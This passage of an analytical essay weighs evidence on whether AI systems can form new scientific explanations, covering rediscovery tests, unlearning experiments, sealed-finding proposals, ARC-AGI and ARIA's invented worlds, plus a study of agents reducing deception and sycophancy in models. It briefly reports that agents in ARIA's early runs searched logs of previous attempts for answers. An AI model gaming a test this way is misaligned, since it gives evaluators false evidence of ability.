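Like the scientists in the survey by Bao and colleagues, these judges may have preferred ideas close to their own. Two rejections are also a small sample. If a conference accepts three papers in ten, two ordinary papers by people will both be rejected about half the time (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). The study does suggest that writing the code was not what stopped the agents, since they got through the engineering and still didn't produce research that the experts would accept.

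Agents did much better in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, August 2026). Working as researchers at Anthropic, the agents tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), in small open models. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

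How strongly this result suggests that the agents had good ideas depends on how many ideas each side could try. If 28 people contribute one idea each, agents try 252, and the two groups' ideas are equally good on average, the best of the 280 will come from the agents 90% of the time. Being able to try more ideas is a real advantage, and a useful one for making models less deceptive. But it is an advantage in searching, like AlphaEvolve's, and it would appear even if each of the agents' guesses were no better than a person's.

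The title's "well-characterized" also matters. Somebody had already described each failure and found a way to measure it, so the agents could tell at once whether a change had helped. Kirgis and colleagues' agents had no such measure. The difference between the two outcomes fits the view that current agents are strong where they can measure progress and weaker where they have to decide what counts as progress. It doesn't prove that view, because the studies also differed in their models, tasks and judges.

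A method can reduce sycophancy even if no one knows why the model flattered its users. An examiner could test whether the agents have an explanation by asking them, before they try their best method on other models, to predict which ones it would fail on.

### Who did what

| Case | Who chose the problem | Who proposed the hypothesis | Who or what judged it | Does it explain a mechanism? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
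| AI co-scientist, spread of cf-PICIs | Penadés's group, which knew the answer | The system | Comparison with the group's own experiments | Yes |
| Robin, ripasudil | People chose the disease, and Robin chose which process in the cells to change | Robin | Tests on cells, which people carried out | Partly, since the role of *ABCA1* is uncertain |
| Anthropic, ART | People chose the enzymes, and an agent chose to follow up the repeats | An agent reported the pattern, but nobody has established its function | Anthropic's scientists, with laboratory tests and published data | No |
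| Epoch AI, training method | Epoch AI | The agents | Measured gain | The score didn't require it |
| Kirgis and colleagues, two open questions | The original researchers | The agents | The original researchers | Neither result was accepted |
| Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, ten failures | People, who had already made the failures measurable | The agents | Measured reduction in the failures | The score didn't require it |

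People chose the broad problem every time, as they did with the Riemann hypothesis. Within that problem, the systems had some choice, though the amount varied a lot. Epoch AI fixed both the goal and the measure. Robin started from a disease and chose what to change in the cells. Anthropic's agents had the loosest brief, and they made their main finding using an approach the brief didn't mention.

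### Is choosing the problem part of the ability?

Deutsch thinks a system that works only on assigned problems lacks something essential. *AI Can’t Do Science…And Neither Can Other Humans* (2025), a post on the physics blog 4gravitons, gives a reason to doubt this. It points out that a language model can trivially be made to act on its own by adding a loop that asks the model what to do, does it, reports the result and asks again. A critic can reply that a person wrote the loop and the model is only pursuing that person's goal. The blogger accepts that this may be true of current AI, but thinks it has awkward implications as a principle. If someone told a "physics AI" to do good physics, and it came up with hypotheses that this person had never imagined, it would be odd to say that it was merely solving the person's problem.

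"Choosing a problem" can mean having the freedom to decide what to work on, with some motive for using it, or having the judgement to see which of many odd facts needs an explanation. Each can exist without the other. Engineers with excellent judgement often work on assigned problems, and a model in a loop can have complete freedom and use it to pursue worthless questions.

Freedom and motive seem to be matters of autonomy. An engineer can grant a system freedom in an afternoon, and withholding it doesn't make the system worse at explaining. A developer may also have good safety reasons to withhold it.

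Judging which problem to work on is part of the ability to conjecture and explain. Before anyone can explain why something is so, someone has to notice that it needs explaining. If an examiner had asked Einstein why inertial and gravitational mass are equal, he would have had much less left to discover. Penadés's question to the AI co-scientist probably helped it in this way, by naming the contrast that mattered.

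Deutsch could object that the two can't be separated, because a thinker who isn't free to drop the assigned goal will eventually miss a discovery outside it, as the imagined machine of 1900 would have missed nuclear power. This is a good argument against narrow briefs, but it is less persuasive against broad ones. Anthropic's agents had room to follow something unexpected while staying within their brief, and a brief such as "find out something important about phages" would leave even more room.

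This kind of judgement can be measured, at least in principle. Anthropic's agents reduced 3,564 candidate families to 19 reports, and the company has publicised one of them. One success isn't enough to tell how good the selection was. In a better test, biologists would pick their own 19 from the same candidates, and a laboratory would investigate the combined list without knowing who had picked which. If the agents' choices led to working systems as often as the biologists' did, it would be hard to argue that the agents can't tell which problems are worth pursuing. The models' poor results in TASTE suggest that the agents might do worse, but this test would rely on laboratory results rather than other researchers' opinions.

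There is also little evidence about who picks the questions in ordinary laboratories that use AI. A much-quoted 2024 paper by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reported that AI had taken over more than half the work of generating ideas at a large materials company. Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?* (2025) mentions the study and now carries a note that the university has "no confidence" in the data.

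Some of the dispute over Anthropic's announcement is about credit, not ability. MIT Technology Review's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* reports the complaint that AI companies present their systems as discoverers, while makers of other scientific tools, such as microscopes, don't. Duede and Friedman's *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery* argues that credit for a discovery depends on successfully crossing a gap in knowledge, not on distinctive mental capacities such as an awareness of one's own reasoning. On that account, an AI system could deserve credit for a discovery even if it lacked those capacities. But the credit would then be little evidence of whether the system can conjecture and explain, and an examiner would still have to look at who noticed the puzzle, who guessed the answer, and what tests the guess has survived.

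## What results would count for or against the claim

The missing-ability claim has two parts, and only the first makes predictions. The first part is that present AI methods can't produce the ability to create explanations. If this is true, no system built with these methods will ever arrive at a good explanation that is new to the system. The second part is that general intelligence requires this ability. No experiment will settle that, because it depends partly on what people choose to mean by general intelligence.

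Defenders of the claim also have to say which methods they mean. Otherwise, they can respond to any success by saying the system used a new method. A reasonable list for 2026 would include training on prediction, reinforcement learning, and software that lets a model keep notes, run code and try again.

### Why one success outweighs many failures

A single clear success would refute the statement that present methods can't create explanations. A failure supports the statement only if a system that had the ability would probably have succeeded. For example, failing to work out quantum gravity doesn't show that a physics student can't explain anything, because a student who could explain other things would probably fail at it too.

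A model's failure is easy to misread because the test harness may have caused it. In July 2026, OpenAI was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved an old problem about graphs, did so badly on the games of ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of the poor performance to the standard harness. No leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the first level of one game, but Sol completed all six levels with a harness that kept its reasoning.

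Bayes' rule gives the size of the difference between a success and a failure:

new odds = old odds × P(result if the ability is missing) / P(result if it isn't)

The table starts from even odds that the claim is true. All the probabilities are invented for illustration.

| Result | Probability if the ability is missing | Probability if it isn't | Belief in the claim afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
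| A small historical model fails | 99% | 95% | 51% |
| A large model fails a clean test | 99% | 70% | 59% |
| A large model passes a clean test | 1% | 30% | 3% |
| A large model passes a test that may have leaked | 20% | 44% | 31% |

The small model's failure is very weak evidence for the claim, because such a model would almost certainly have failed whether or not the claim is true. Ten such failures would not be independent evidence, since all ten models would fail for the same reason. If they were independent, they would raise belief in the claim to 60%. A clean success would lower a committed sceptic's belief in the claim from 90% to 23%.

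The last row assumes that a leak alone would produce a pass one time in five. The chance of a pass if the ability is present is then 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 44%, and a pass loses most of its value as evidence. A stronger test therefore needs to make leaks rare and give a capable system a good chance of passing. Most proposals do better at preventing leaks than at giving a capable system that chance.

### The Einstein test

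Benrimoh and colleagues published their version of the rediscovery test in *Communications of the ACM* in May 2026. It resembles Hassabis's proposal but has more safeguards. Developers must submit their system's design and training method before a committee chooses a historical breakthrough, so nobody can prepare a system for one particular discovery. The system learns from a collection of knowledge that predates the breakthrough and can request experiments. To pass, it must produce a solution formally equivalent to the historical one, or a better one.

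Matching a theory's equations is the wrong standard for explanation, as the history of special relativity shows. In 1887, Albert Michelson and Edward Morley failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* recounts that Hendrik Lorentz kept the ether and proposed that objects moving through it get shorter in the direction of travel. By 1904, he had published the equations for space and time that special relativity also uses. A model trained on everything written before 1905 could copy those equations and come close to passing without Einstein's idea. The committee could ask the model what would happen to the shortening if there were no ether, because that would remove its cause in Lorentz's account but leave Einstein's account unchanged.

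The test is expensive because each breakthrough requires training a new model from scratch. Old text is also scarce. Using a more recent discovery would help with the scarcity. For example, when biologists explained the CRISPR repeats in 2005, a lot of research was already available in digital form. But many more documents would need reliable dates.

A sceptic could attribute a pass to one stray document, or to the testing team accidentally hinting in the initial instructions at what turned out to matter. A failure on a breakthrough this hard would be weak evidence, even from a very large model, because nearly every physicist of 1904 would have failed too.

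### Removing an answer and asking for it again

*Unlearning as Ablation* (Yang, 2025) proposes removing a result from a modern model, together with everything that leads to it, including paraphrases and intermediate steps. This would use unlearning, which researchers developed mainly to remove private data, copyrighted text and dangerous instructions. Yang would check whether a little extra training brings the result back. The model would then try to derive it again from permitted axioms and tools, and a proof checker or a hidden set of tests would check the answer.

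It is hard to decide what counts as "everything that leads to it" when removing a theorem from the training data, since the axioms lead to the theorem too. Researchers have to remove enough that the model can't remember the answer, but leave enough to make success possible. Yang thinks a failure would show that the model depends on stored fragments, but it might only show that the researchers removed something necessary.

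Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, tried the idea on 20 classic algorithms and three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. For each algorithm, they trained a copy of each model to give readable answers that revealed nothing about the algorithm. They then gave the copy programming problems with a time limit based on the speed of the missing algorithm. The copy could run code and received comments on its failed attempts. It had 128 attempts at each algorithm without hints, and another 128 at each of two levels of hints.

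Without hints, nine of the 20 algorithms were not recovered by any of the models. One of the nine was Moore's voting algorithm, which finds the item that makes up more than half of a list. It keeps one candidate and a counter. The counter goes up when the next item matches the candidate and down when it doesn't, and when the counter is at zero, the next item becomes the candidate. The majority item survives because every other item can cancel at most one copy of it. The algorithm takes only a few lines of code, but all 384 attempts without hints failed. With a step-by-step description, the three models succeeded in 100%, 88% and 44% of attempts, so they could write the program but hadn't thought of the method themselves.

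Comments from a stronger model on its failures didn't help one of the models recover more algorithms. It recovered ten of the 20 with or without them, although the share of attempts that succeeded was higher with comments (36.6%) than without (20.5%). This is modest evidence against the view that generating and testing guesses is enough, at least for small models and a budget of 128 attempts.

Zhao and colleagues treat these recovery rates as an approximate upper limit on what the models could invent, because some knowledge probably survived the unlearning, which is a good reason to doubt the successes. One model recovered Dijkstra's algorithm for shortest paths in 88% of attempts, but in all three models the unlearning had removed this algorithm less thoroughly than any other. Between 18% and 28% of their answers to questions about it still contained some trace of it.

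The failures are also doubtful evidence, because unlearning can damage a model. After one model unlearned a method used in decompressing files, its score on a mathematics competition fell from 82% to 46%. It then failed to recover the method, and nobody can tell how much the damage contributed. As a control, researchers could make another copy of the model forget an unrelated algorithm and see whether it also gets worse at finding the one they are testing.

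Another experiment left the models' knowledge intact and only stopped them from writing an algorithm's name. Success rates fell by 23 percentage points on average, so the name apparently helped the models remember. But they still solved 92.5% of the problems at least once. *AInstein*, by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, uses a test that is easier to run, restating famous discoveries as puzzles without the technical terms. This makes the answers harder to recall but doesn't remove them from the model's knowledge, so a model may still solve a puzzle by remembering the answer.

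Removing knowledge from a model costs far less than training a new one, but only the developer can do it if the model's weights are secret. For now, a sceptic can attribute any success to leftover knowledge, and an enthusiast can attribute any failure to the models being small and damaged. Repeating the experiment on a leading model, with the control, would weaken the enthusiast's explanation.

### Sealed findings

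An unpublished finding doesn't have to be removed from an AI system's training data before the system is tested on it. Penadés's question to Google's AI co-scientist was such a test, because his group had already found the answer but not published it. Laboratories could do this routinely by depositing finished results with a neutral organisation, letting AI systems answer the questions, and publishing afterwards. It would cost little money, but researchers would have to delay their papers and risk someone else publishing first.

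But as that case showed, earlier papers may contain much of the answer, and the authors word the question with hindsight. In a better test, a laboratory would write its question before running the experiment, when it doesn't yet know which facts matter. AI systems and outside specialists would each submit a sealed explanation and prediction, and the experiment would then test them.

Including specialists matters most, because their success rate provides an estimate for the number that was made up in the Bayesian example. Suppose they find the right explanation for 12 of 40 questions, or 30%. If the questions are independent, a system as good as the specialists would have less than one chance in a million of missing all 40 (0.7⁴⁰). Missing all 40 would therefore be strong evidence that the system lacked the specialists' ability, whereas failing to rediscover relativity could not be.

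The British research funding agency ARIA has tried something similar with invented worlds. ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) describes five worlds, each with about five laws unlike those on Earth. The agency keeps the laws secret so that they don't end up in training data. An AI system experiments for up to 24 hours and then submits a theory. GPT-5.5 found all five laws of the chemistry world, but neither it nor Gemini 3.5 Flash found more than three in ecology, physics or genetics. Those three worlds had some laws that no model found.

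The scoring favours the models because it doesn't penalise wrong laws and counts only the best of three runs. A model with a one-in-three chance of finding a law in each run would get credit for it about 70% of the time. Because of the secrecy, outsiders can't check whether the laws that no model found were discoverable at all. ARIA could check this by giving people the same instruments. There was also an unexpected leak in its early runs, when agents searched the logs of previous attempts for answers.

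ARIA also asks readers for experiments that could settle whether models can come up with hypotheses that go "against the canon". Sealed guesses could be such an experiment if the organisers included questions on which most specialists turned out to be wrong. A system that was often right on those questions couldn't have found the answers by following the majority.

### ARC Prize's plans

In September 2026, after GPT-6 Astra had nearly completed ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize wrote that it was looking for ways to evaluate "open-ended innovation". Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that the foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027 and to aim it at an "invention gap", with tasks that require new ideas rather than applying known ones.

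If the foundation keeps its earlier approach, it will control leaks with private tasks and test the tasks on members of the public. These tests would again show how often people succeed, provided the foundation also reports the failures. Testing hundreds of people costs much less than training a historical model.

The hard part will be scoring open-ended tasks, because the best answer may be one the designers never thought of. One option would be to score an invention by what it does. For example, a player in an artificial world might have to move water uphill, and any device that worked would count. To check whether the player can explain why the device works, the examiner could then change one property of the world and ask the player whether the device would still work.

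A sceptic could dismiss a high score by saying that developers had trained their models on similar tasks. That worry is realistic, because people are already designing for the test. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger sketch how their program might handle ARC-AGI-4. An enthusiast could blame a low score on the harness, since GPT-6.2 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 differ by about 30 points between the two official harnesses. The foundation could prevent that argument by naming the harness that counts before anyone runs the test.

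### When the criteria move

Sceptics have a reputation for changing their criteria after a machine meets them, but enthusiasts do it too. When Benrimoh and colleagues first released the Einstein test in January 2025, its title presented it as a test of superintelligence. The 2026 version presents it as a test of whether AI can produce transformative science. The new description is more sensible, but someone could now cite the same pass as proof of superintelligence or of the ability to produce transformative science.

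Checking only the results one dislikes is a less obvious kind of shifting. OpenAI was right to investigate Sol's low score, and the fault it found was real. But if developers look for faults only after bad results, they will miss the faults that raise scores. Sceptics make the opposite mistake when they search the training data after a success but accept a failure without reading the logs.

Writing the criteria down beforehand would make it harder for either side to explain away the result. The two sides would agree on the system, the harness, the budget, the number of attempts, who judges the answers, and which checks the judges will run whatever the result. Each side would also record how likely it thinks a pass is. That record would stop a sceptic who wrote down 1% from later calling a success unsurprising, or an enthusiast who wrote down 90% from calling a failure meaningless.

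Criteria fixed in advance can still be bad, and some questions only occur to people once they see an answer. Both problems are reasons to run a second test rather than reinterpret the results of the first.

RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years* (2025), which predates the mathematical results of 2026, treats a new conceptual idea as much more conclusive than an impressive computation, as long as people can understand the idea once someone explains it and then build on it. The Jacobian counterexample comes close to meeting this criterion, but mathematicians supplied most of the explanation. The criterion would be easier to apply if it specified a field, a deadline and how many researchers have to build on the idea.

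### What a forecaster could watch for

The effect of these results on an AGI forecast depends on how much the claim, if true, would delay AGI. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a forecaster gives AGI by 2030 a 5% chance if the claim is true and a 50% chance if it is false. At even odds on the claim, the forecast is 27.5%. A small historical model's failure lowers it to 27%, a large model's failure on a clean test lowers it to about 24%, and a clean success raises it to about 49%. Tests that could produce a convincing success therefore deserve the most attention, along with failures on tasks where people with the same information succeed.

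Several developments could provide such evidence fairly soon:

- Someone repeats the removal experiment on a much larger model. If it recovers short but unobvious methods such as Moore's, without hints and after careful checks for leftover knowledge, the claim is in trouble.
- Larger historical models start to find minor inventions from after their cutoff. A steady rise with size would count against the claim more than one lucky answer would. If scores on school science rose and the number of inventions stayed at zero, that would count for it.
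- ARC Prize publishes the first scores on ARC-AGI-4, along with how many people failed each task. Early scores are the most informative, because developers will have had little time to practise.
- A laboratory or funding agency runs a sealed test with specialists as well as AI systems. Nobody seems to have done this on a large scale, although it needs no new technology.
- Researchers in some field adopt a concept that an AI system introduced, and the system's logs show that nobody suggested it.
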